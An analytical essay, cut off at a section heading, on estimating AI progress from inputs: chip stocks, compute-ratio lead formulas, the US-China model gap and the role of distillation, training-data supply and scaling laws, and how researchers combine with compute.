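Outsiders rarely know how much compute went into a particular model, but they can often estimate how many chips its developer has. To use that estimate in place of training compute, they have to assume that developers with more chips use more compute to train their best models, and that developers don't draw much on one another's models.

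### How analysts count chips

Analysts usually start by estimating how many chips have been sold. They divide a chipmaker's revenue from a chip by its price, or multiply the number of silicon wafers a factory processes by the number of working chips per wafer. They convert each type of chip into H100 equivalents, then use company reports, known orders and data centre sites to divide the total among owners. Suppose a company earns $10 billion from a chip that sells for $40,000. It has sold 250,000 chips, and if each does the work of 2.5 H100s, together they equal 625,000 H100s. If the real price was $50,000, the estimate falls to 500,000.

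China's stock is harder to count because part of its supply is secret. The Chinese total in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* includes Huawei chips made from wafers from TSMC in Taiwan. Tighter sanctions would reduce that supply to whatever Huawei could smuggle. Converting Chinese chips into H100 equivalents also tends to overstate their usefulness. Large training runs need fast links between chips, and Huawei's newest linking system has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

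RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of the world's AI compute at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, which Just Security cites, put the American share at about 74%. Estimates for single companies are rougher. In older figures from the AI Futures Project, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek about 1%.

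RAND's shares imply that the United States had about six times as much compute as China. More recent estimates are higher. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put the American advantage at about 10 times in a 2026 report, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts it at about 16. The American lead may have grown, but the estimates also count different things. For example, IFP puts the advantage at 50 to 100 times when it compares the computing power each side produces.

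Most of the difference between IFP's two ratios comes from Chinese access to chips that American companies designed. IFP lists four routes: approved sales, smuggling, production at foreign foundries for possible Chinese front companies, and cloud rental. The White House has asserted that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, then the best Chinese model, on Nvidia GB300s rented through a cloud service in Thailand. A count of chips in China would leave out that compute, so the useful figure is the compute a country's developers can use, wherever it is located. This figure is harder to estimate because rental contracts are usually private.

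### From a stock to a model

Only a small part of a developer's compute goes into the final training run of its best model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $2 billion went to serving users and $5 billion to research and development. Less than half of the $5 billion went to final training runs of released models, and most of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models.

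Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that two smaller developers, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI, also spend much more on experiments than on final runs. This is a little surprising, because if they could simply copy larger companies' discoveries, they would need few experiments and could use most of their compute for final runs.

The division of compute also changes too quickly to apply the 2024 proportions to later years. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, the share of American companies' compute used for reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model learns by trial and error, has risen from about a twentieth in early 2024 to more than half now.

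Because the final training run uses such a small part of total compute, a country with far fewer chips can still carry out a very large one. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* judged that China had enough chips for a run on about 100,000 GPUs, the size of xAI's cluster in Memphis, and possibly for runs several times larger. A smaller stock of chips limits how many such projects a country can support, how many experiments each can run, and how many customers they can serve. CSIS expects even a single frontier run to become difficult if it needs millions of chips by 2030.

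Chinese developers don't seem to have used this option. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took $5.8\times10^{24}$ FLOP and DeepSeek-V3.2 took $4.2\times10^{24}$. Its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4, which it labels speculative, are $6.6\times10^{25}$ and $5\times10^{26}$. One reason is that China's chips are spread across many companies. On the older figures above, a single project with the whole country's 12% would come close to Google's 15%, but DeepSeek had only about 1%.

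### Google, Meta and xAI

Among the large American companies, the order of chip stocks does not match the order of models. These are the best scores for selected developers in Epoch AI's data up to May 2026:

| Developer | Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156.2 |
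| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155.1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 |

Google had perhaps two or three times as much compute as OpenAI, according to the older company estimates, yet it led only briefly. In Epoch's data, Gemini 3 Pro took first place in November 2025 and lost it to OpenAI about three weeks later. Gemini 3.1 Pro regained it in February 2026 and kept it for two weeks. Part of the explanation is that Google uses its chips for much more than Gemini, including search, advertising and its cloud customers.

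Hindustan Times notes that each of America's tech giants has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined. But Meta's Muse Spark was only 3.5 points ahead of Kimi K2.6, which the startup Moonshot released twelve days later. The frontier usually advances 14 points a year, so this is a three-month lead. However, Meta also uses its chips to run its social networks and advertising business.

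xAI is the hardest case because it did put its compute into very large training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took almost 90 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-R1, which came out a month earlier. At 9 ECI points for each tenfold increase, Grok 3 should have been about 17 points ahead. It scored 138.7 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.3. DeepSeek had trained its model to reason at length, and that seems to have been worth more than the extra compute. Even xAI's own Grok-3 mini, a smaller model that Epoch tested with high reasoning effort, scored two points above Grok 3.

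Grok 4 did better than its place in the table suggests, because it was ten months old by then. When it came out in July 2025, it was level with OpenAI's o3 at the top of the index. GPT-5, which was trained with much less compute, passed it within a month.

These cases are evidence against ranking American companies by the chips they hold. Compute can still serve as a rough guide to capability, since every model that led the index in this period came from a company with a lot of it.

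### How many months of lead should compute buy?

A compute advantage can be converted into an expected lead in time. Suppose the leader's training compute grows by a factor of *g* each year and better methods multiply the value of each operation by a factor of *a*. Its effective compute then grows by *g·a* a year. The follower uses the same methods and its compute grows at the same rate, but it always has 1/*R* as much. It is level with the leader of *L* years ago if the leader's effective compute has grown by exactly *R* since then:

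$$(g\,a)^L = R \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{months} = 12L = \frac{12\ln R}{\ln(g\,a)}$$

The formula works for any relationship between effective compute and score in which more effective compute means a higher score. Under any such relationship, equal effective compute gives equal capability.

The table uses *g* = 5, the growth rate of the largest training runs, and three rates of improvement in methods (3, 6 and 10). Published estimates of the improvement rate vary so widely that 10 is as defensible as the two lower values.

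| Compute ratio *R* | *a* = 3 | *a* = 6 | *a* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 (RAND's shares) | 8 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| 16 | 12 months | 10 months | 9 months |
| 50 | 17 months | 14 months | 12 months |

Because the formula uses the logarithm of *R*, large advantages produce fairly short leads. Doubling the ratio adds only about two and a half to three months at the two lower rates. This helps to explain Google's position. Having twice OpenAI's compute should give Google a lead shorter than the time between major releases, and a good idea or a delayed launch can easily reverse the order. A tenfold advantage is much harder to overcome. The newsletter ChinaTalk applied the same logic to policy in a December 2026 analysis, concluding that American developers could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than most people expect.

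The formula assumes that both sides are equally efficient and put the same share of their stock into their best model. It is also sensitive to *g*. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, so growth was at most about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage would be worth about 12 months with *a* = 6 and 18 months with *a* = 3.

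scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes the backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability) from the forward-looking gap (how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability). The formula gives the backward-looking gap. The two are equal only if the follower keeps growing as fast as the leader did, and a country that was losing access to chips would need longer than the formula gives.

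### The observed gap

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier on the ECI by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The formula gives a lag of 8 to 12 months for compute ratios of 10 to 16 and *a* between 3 and 6. China has therefore done somewhat better than expected from its compute, although RAND's lower ratio or faster improvement in methods would remove the discrepancy.

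Later estimates fall in roughly the same range but disagree about the direction:

- The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind, with the gap widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant gap.
- Britain's AI Security Institute found the gap narrowing. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.
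- Kimi K3 was six to eight months behind, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.
- Epoch AI put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that figure and suggests the gap could grow to nine months.

The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement. In DeepSeek's own report, DeepSeek V4 Pro was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but it did worse in CAISI's private tests. In CAISI's tests it was closer to GPT-5, except in mathematics, where it nearly matched the best American models. Developers can prepare for public benchmarks, so results from those alone may understate the gap.

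The estimated lag also depends on how analysts convert scores into months. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months, and by 8 ECI points, since January 2026. But at 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026. The first American model to score at least that much was Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, but it scored well above that, at 153.5. If the frontier rose steadily from GPT-5 (150.0, in August 2025) to Gemini 3 Pro in November, it passed 151.6 in late September, and the gap is almost seven months.

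The gap between open and closed models is now nearly the same as the gap between Chinese and American models, because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models. The two gaps would differ more if Chinese developers kept their best models closed, or if a large American company released the weights of a frontier model.

All these figures use release dates. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

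Comparing individual developers shows more clearly that the American lead is smaller than the formula predicts. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so the formula predicts that Anthropic leads Zhipu by at least 8 to 10 months. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 reached 149.9 in April 2026, four and a half months after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got the same score.

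Comparing Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5 by training compute instead of spending gives a similar result. Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's model, used about 11 times less compute, which should lower its score by 9.5 points, but it came out almost six months later, and better methods should have raised its score by 3.3 points in that time. It should have been about 6 points behind GPT-5 but was less than 2 points behind. The unexplained 4 points equal about four months of progress at the frontier. Both comparisons are imprecise, since the error margins on these scores are several points wide and GPT-5's compute is a guess, but their results agree in direction.

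### Distillation

Distillation is the explanation that gets the most attention. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) describes it as a common and often legitimate technique. A developer can choose which skills to transfer from the stronger model by choosing which prompts to give it.

Chinese companies have distilled American models on a large scale, against the terms of service. Helen Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's report to the US Senate that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. Anthropic later reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have come close to American models only through talent, distillation and gaps in the export controls. It sells the models being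 copied and campaigns for tighter controls, so it has an interest in a high estimate of distillation.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has made the most explicit attempt to measure how much distillation narrows the American lead over China. According to ChinaTalk's description, IFP starts with the compute that the leading American developers can use, which is about 16 times what their Chinese rivals have even when rented chips are included. From the past relationship between compute and capability, it calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 months, or half, of that lead. The remaining gap is close to the observed one.

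Half of a 16-fold advantage is a factor of four on a logarithmic scale, so IFP's estimate implies that distillation has the same effect as quadrupling a Chinese developer's compute. Epoch AI made a similar guess in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, that distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of several, but less than ten. The two estimates are not independent, because both rely on the same DeepSeek experiments.

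In those experiments, DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on the output of its large reasoning model, R1. The saving in pretraining compute was several orders of magnitude on MATH but only several-fold on GPQA Diamond, a science test. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% on MATH but 34% on GPQA, where R1 scored 72%. Distillation seems to transfer mathematical technique far more easily than broad knowledge, so any estimate of its value depends heavily on the benchmarks. Epoch's estimate also draws on Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed its rivals with a sixth of the training data. Epoch treats this sixfold difference as an upper limit on the effect of distillation, which was only one part of the training recipe.

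The 13-month figure is just as uncertain. A 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months only if effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, slightly slower than in the first column of the table. If methods improve sixfold a year, the expected lead is 10 months, which leaves only three months to attribute to distillation. If they improve tenfold a year, it leaves less than two. The share attributable to distillation is smaller still if the true American lead is nine months, as ChinaTalk suspects.

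IFP's 2026 report has the same problem. It estimates that a tenfold compute advantage gives America a lead of about eight months, and cites an American AI industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven more. A tenfold advantage would produce that combined 15-month lead only if effective compute grew about sixfold a year. But the report also says that training efficiency alone may be improving at least tenfold a year, and at that rate the compute advantage would give a lead of about seven months at most. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in Hindustan Times, gives a more cautious estimate that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation.

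### The case for a smaller role

Several people who know distillation well doubt that it explains so much. Beren (2026), whose company Zyphra also distills, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that developers mostly use distilled data as a starting point, before the reinforcement learning that produces the real jumps in capability. He says Chinese developers choose distillation because it is much cheaper and easier than paying human experts to write examples, and that China has plenty of experts who could do the work. If so, losing access to American models would cost Chinese developers money and some delay, but they could still get the same capabilities another way.

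Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looked at what the three companies in Anthropic's first report had used Claude for, and found the likely effect "very mixed". It describes most distillation as fairly ordinary work, such as cleaning and rewriting existing data, which many models could do, but says that a well-chosen set of outputs can produce large gains in a particular skill. Kyle Chan testified to a House committee that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese developers have made real innovations, which American researchers recognise.

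The disagreement is mostly about whether training on another model's answers (distillation) can replace reinforcement learning or only prepare a model for it. DeepSeek's experiments support the first view for small models on mathematics tests. One small model went from 14.6% to 45.8% on a competition test after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's best model. Nobody has published an equivalent test for a frontier-sized model that then goes through its own reinforcement learning, which is the case that matters here. Epoch AI takes the middle position that distillation helps with reasoning, but developers with little compute probably still have to build their own training environments and do their own reinforcement learning.

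Some people in China think that distillation holds their companies back. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling any outside company's models, partly because he thought that copying Claude could at best narrow the gap and would be a difficult way to overtake it.

### Other ways to follow a leader

Distillation is only one advantage of being second, so ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind. A follower can use efficiency gains that the leader has already paid to test. It can buy specialised datasets and training environments a few months after release, when they cost much less. It can also learn from published work, gossip and new employees, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk therefore thinks that drafting is worth somewhat more than IFP's 6.5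 months, and that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

Epoch AI is more sceptical that the spread of ideas lets companies with less compute catch up. It accepts that copying happens quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, within seven months, and several companies had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But large companies can read DeepSeek's papers too, and a company that understood a new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Epoch also doesn't see much reason to expect companies with less compute to invent better methods faster, since testing methods takes compute. It concludes that copying and distillation together probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

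That conclusion fits the observed gap, which is shorter than the formula gives but hasn't closed. But it makes any estimate of a follower's capability based only on the follower's own chips less reliable. How much less depends on how freely American companies let others use their models.

Changes in American policy may soon give a better measurement. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect distillation. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though Anthropic expects them to find ways around it. The defences are weaker for coding agents, because customers have to see what the agents do. If distillation is worth six months and the defences hold, the gap should widen noticeably over the next few generations of models, but it should change much less if Beren is right.

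The US government tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has already delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. A wider gap could therefore come from the loss of compute, the loss of outputs from American models, or both.

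## Training data

For the amount of text a model trains on, most of the information is already in the compute figure. Analysts usually estimate the training compute of a language model with this approximation:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

*C* is training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For models that use only part of the network for each token, *N* includes only the parameters in use.

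Doubling the training tokens for a model of a given size doubles its training compute. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from model size and token count for their 809 models, so a separate term for tokens in their regression would have measured only how each developer divided its compute between model size and data.

Analysts often have no token count that is independent of compute. Epoch AI's list of language models with known or estimated dataset sizes, which runs to August 2025, has no Claude or Gemini models, and nothing from OpenAI between GPT-4 and the open-weight gpt-oss models. When developers keep the number secret, analysts may work it out from compute, but the result can't improve a prediction that already uses compute. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated about 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra by assuming that compute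 was split efficiently between model size and data. Epoch's list puts GPT-4 at 4.9 trillion.

### How much the split matters

Developers used to put most of their extra compute into larger models. The standard advice from 2020 was that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this by training over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted a formula for the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token (the logarithm of its perplexity):

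$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The published constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the error added by having too few parameters and too few tokens.

According to the formula, Gopher, a model from Google's DeepMind, was much too large for the amount of text it was trained on. The team then trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times as many tokens. The corrected constants in the table come from a later replication.

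| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute from 6*ND* | $5.0\times10^{23}$ | $5.9\times10^{23}$ |
| Size penalty, published constants | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data penalty, published constants | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss, published constants | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Predicted loss, corrected constants | 2.00 | 1.97 |
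| Score on MMLU, an exam-style test | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Chinchilla's smaller size raised its predicted loss by 0.03, but the extra text lowered it by almost 0.09. It also did better on nearly all the other tests.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the constants in their paper *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. The original constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20 and the 2022 paper's other two methods also gave about 20. The original fitting program had stopped too early because the 2022 team averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit even worse. The new constants, *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, give a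 best ratio of about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice also held under changed assumptions.

With the corrected constants, a model with the best split could have matched Gopher's predicted loss using about half of Gopher's compute. At 9 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute, that saving is worth a little under 3 points. Later developers used more data per parameter than the best split. Meta trained Llama 3-70B on 15 trillion tokens, over 200 per parameter, and the formula implies that this took about 1.7 times the compute the best split would have needed for the same loss. Even at the extremes of 1 and 200 tokens per parameter, knowing the split changes the estimate by a factor of about two, whereas efficiency differed 41-fold between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles in the regression.

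The figure for Llama is less certain than the one for Gopher because Llama's training run was far larger than any in the original experiments. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the formula's predictions get worse the further they go beyond the compute used to fit it.

Meta's choice was reasonable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a developer with many users can save money overall by training it for longer than the formula recommends.

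### Text that exists and text that developers can use

A claim about how much data a developer has could refer to the text that exists, the text the developer may use, or the text it trains on. The three amounts differ by large factors.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on the indexed web from the size of Google's index. About 250 billion pages, at 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, comes to roughly 440 trillion tokens. When they accounted for the uncertainty in each number, they got a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They estimated that the whole web, including private messages and closed platforms, holds about 3,100 trillion tokens.

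Much web text is too low in quality to be useful for training. "Will we run out of data?" estimates that developers could train on 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. A model can also learn from the same text several times, which the paper treats as equivalent to having three to five times as much text. With both adjustments, it estimates an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

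Site owners and copyright holders restrict what developers may take from that stock. Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026) reports that about 79% of large news sites now block AI companies' crawlers, though it doesn't name the survey. It values News Corp's licensing deals at about $400 million and Reddit's at about $60 million a year. Some AI companies are also buying second-hand books in orders of 1,000 to a million, according to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*. A million books of 100,000 words each would contain about 125 billion tokens, less than 1% of what Llama 3-70B trained on. The buyers are presumably looking for better text, since the web has far more text than the books do.

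Developers train on still smaller amounts. Epoch lists DeepSeek-V3 at 15 trillion tokens, Meta's Llama 4 models at 30 trillion and Alibaba's Qwen3 at 36 trillion. The last of these is about an eighth of the effective stock. Epoch also lists gpt-oss-120b at 150 trillion, but this is probably another count derived from compute, because dividing the model's compute by six times its 5.1 billion active parameters gives about the same number.

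### The forecast that text will run out

The first version of *Will we run out of data?*, from 2022, predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. The prediction was wrong because it undervalued web text. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could be better for training than books and papers, which raised the estimated stock of high-quality text fivefold. Evidence that models could train on the same text more than once raised the estimate of the effective stock by another factor of two to five.

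The 2024 version moved the median date for running out of text to 2028, with an 80% chance that it falls between 2026 and 2032. By then the largest training run would use about $5\times10^{28}$ FLOP. If developers trained smaller models for longer, as Meta did, the text would run out sooner, in 2027 with moderate overtraining and in 2025 with the most extreme overtraining.

That is still the estimate people cite, and Xataka's *El mundo se está quedando sin datos* repeated the range in June 2026. The most extreme scenario didn't happen, but the main forecast has held up reasonably well so far. It assumed that the largest datasets would grow 2.4 times a year, and they did between Llama 3 in April 2024 and Qwen3 in April 2025. At that rate, a model would train on 300 trillion tokens in about autumn 2027. However, two models are thin evidence for a growth rate, and both have open weights.

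Demand for text at the frontier may now be growing more slowly than the forecast assumed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still puts growth in frontier training compute at fivefold a year. If developers split compute efficiently between model size and data, the number of training tokens grows with the square root of compute, or about 2.2 times a year. But that relationship applies to pretraining. OpenAI cut back pretraining for GPT-5, as Transformer notes, and American companies have shifted much of their compute to reinforcement learning.

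Progress could continue for a while after developers used up the available text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers could keep training larger models on the same 300 trillion tokens, and that the gains would level off after the equivalent of about a hundredfold increase in compute.

### Why a better dataset can be smaller

A token from a physics textbook counts the same as a token of spam, so a developer can improve its data while reducing its token count. Villalobos and colleagues describe an experiment by Marion and colleagues that shows this. Ordinary filtering and deduplication cut a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to 20% of its original size. The researchers then scored the remaining text by perplexity and discarded half of it. Models trained on the remaining 10% of the original did better than models trained on the full 20%, so repeating the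 selected text worked at least as well as adding the discarded half.

The gain from the last step was modest, smaller than the gain from tripling the dataset. In another experiment, careful selection helped about as much as adding 20% more data. But both experiments started with text that had already passed ordinary filters, so they don't measure the difference between good data and raw web pages.

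Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for higher-quality data. A low token count could therefore mean that a developer has little data or that its data is very good.

The compute variable in the regression on 809 models reflects the amount of training data but not its quality. Mertens and colleagues list high-quality datasets among the things that could make one developer more efficient than another. They can estimate that advantage only from the scores of models already released, so they cannot estimate it for a new developer or a newly improved dataset.

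### Synthetic text and reinforcement-learning environments

Counting becomes even harder when models write the training text. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. That is three times what Llama 3-70B trained on, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's useful data grew by that amount. Villalobos and colleagues note that repeated training on model outputs can make a model's writing more uniform and less realistic, although mixing in human text reduces the problem.

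Synthetic data has worked best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, coding and games. Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions to a hard problem and a checker finds that three are correct. The developer could measure this data by the text of all 1,000 solutions, the three correct solutions or the single problem. If a stronger model writes the solutions, as in distillation, the same number of tokens may be more useful for training.

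Reinforcement learning adds environments, each of which combines a task, the software in which the model works on it, and a rule for scoring the result. If a model makes 64 attempts at each of 1,000 coding tasks, using 20,000 tokens per attempt, it generates 1.28 billion tokens. But common training methods work by comparing attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. The same environments could therefore be useless to a weak model, valuable to a better one and useless again to the best. Estimating their value requires knowing how capable the model already is, which is what the input measure was supposed to predict.

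Different kinds of training data are measured in different units. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) counts words for language models, images for vision models and timesteps for models that play games, and warns against comparing across these categories.

Money would provide a common unit, but developers publish little about what they spend on environments. Exame cites unnamed industry reports that acquiring data now accounts for up to 30% of the cost of training some advanced models. This would be a large change since 2024, when Villalobos and colleagues wrote that developers spent far more on compute than on data. The 30% figure doesn't separate licensed text from environments. Spending would also overstate the leaders' advantage, because followers pay much less for similar data.

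### Does having more internet users help?

NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* says China arguably has a structural advantage in data because it has over a billion internet users and very large digital platforms. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that people uploaded 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens to the internet in 2024. If Chinese users, about a fifth of the world's total, uploaded a fifth of that, they would have contributed 36 trillion to 100 trillion tokens.

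However, that text can improve a language model only if it reaches a developer. Most of it goes to platforms, and Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that WeChat and Douyin don't share their data with outside developers. La Nación's *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos* describes a similar problem across the country, with data scattered among companies and government agencies. The open web has much less Chinese text than the number of users would suggest. Stan cites a share of 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English. If that share applies to the 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web, about 7 trillion would be Chinese before filtering.

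Companies that own platforms could train on their own data, if privacy rules allowed it. That would give ByteDance or Tencent an advantage, but not Chinese developers in general. Token counts don't show such an advantage so far. ByteDance, which owns Douyin, trained Doubao-1.5-pro on 9 trillion tokens, while DeepSeek, which has no social network, used 15 trillion for V3. Social media posts are probably worse training text than ordinary web pages, and much user data, such as clicks and payments, isn't text.

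Stan's article claims the opposite, that a shortage of Chinese text could hold China back as much as the shortage of chips. The token counts don't support that either. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on more tokens than Meta used for Llama 4. The open web has perhaps 7 trillion tokens of Chinese, so most of Qwen3's training tokens must have come from other languages, private sources or synthetic text. A lack of Chinese text could make a model worse at Chinese without much affecting its mathematics or coding.

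The case for a Chinese data advantage may be stronger for data that isn't on the internet. Chen (2026), in *Why data may become China’s most durable advantage in the AI race*, presents data as an area where China has a better chance of winning while the United States restricts its access to technology. The Chinese government plans to build validated datasets by 2028 for fields that include manufacturing, robotics and autonomous driving. Xataka argues that Western AI companies can't easily copy these datasets because the data come from sensors and machines in industrial settings. China's advantage would then depend on its number of factories rather than internet users, and the data would probably improve robots more than scores on the mostly text-based tests behind the ECI. Some of the data may not stay exclusive, since La Nación reports that China has already put large government datasets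 online for anyone to download.

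## Researchers

Developers with similar compute and data can get different results, partly because their researchers differ. Researchers are useful as an input measure only if someone can assess them before their models are released.

Headcount is the easiest measure to assess, but it leaves out how good the researchers are and whether they have enough compute to test their ideas. Suppose a company has 5,000 chips for experiments. A team of 50 has 100 chips per person, while a team of 500 has 10. The larger team has more ideas, but each person waits ten times as long for an experiment of the same size to finish. Which team makes faster progress depends on how far good judgement can replace experiments.

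### Counting researchers

Counts of company staff usually cover all employees. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that total staff at frontier developers grew by a factor of two to three each year between 2023 and 2025, but cautions that the number of researchers may not have grown at the same rate. If a company triples its staff from 1,000 to 3,000 mainly by hiring salespeople, its research staff might grow by only 50%, from 600 to 900.

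To compare countries, analysts often count the researchers who publish at a large AI conference such as NeurIPS, recording where each one studied and where they work now. Counts by place of study and place of work can differ widely. If 40 of 100 researchers took their first degree in country X but only 20 work there, X has trained at least twice as many of them as it employs. Place of work is the better guide to what a country can build now, while place of study is more useful for estimating how many researchers it could have if fewer of them left.

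Both counts miss many of the people who matter most for frontier models, because the leading companies keep much of their best work secret. They also give an academic with one paper on a minor topic the same weight as a company's best-known scientist, and they may leave out the engineer who made that company's largest training run work.

Studies of DeepSeek's authors examine one frontier developer rather than a whole country. DeepSeek names contributors in its technical reports, so analysts can look up their degrees and previous employers. This gives a closer view of researcher quality than a national count, but analysts chose DeepSeek because its models had done well. If most of its authors had trained entirely in China, that would show that such a team can succeed. Analysts would also need author lists from companies whose models did badly to test whether that background predicts success.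 Author lists also rarely show how much each person contributed.

### How people and compute combine

Even a perfect count of researchers would have to be combined with compute. Economists often combine two inputs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

$$F(K,L) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

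*K* is research compute, *L* is research labour and *F* is the research effort they produce together. The weight γ sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, sets how easily one can replace the other. When σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits how much the other can contribute. When σ is exactly 1, the function becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$.

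Suppose γ is one half and a company has one unit of each input, which gives a research effort of 1. The table shows what happens if the company adds researchers but no compute.

| σ | Twice the labour | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 30 |

If σ is 0.5, research effort can never exceed 2, however many people the company hires. If σ is 2, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort 30-fold. The value of σ therefore matters little when two developers have similar numbers of researchers per chip, but a great deal when a developer has lost access to chips and hopes to make up for them with researchers.

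### An attempt to measure substitution

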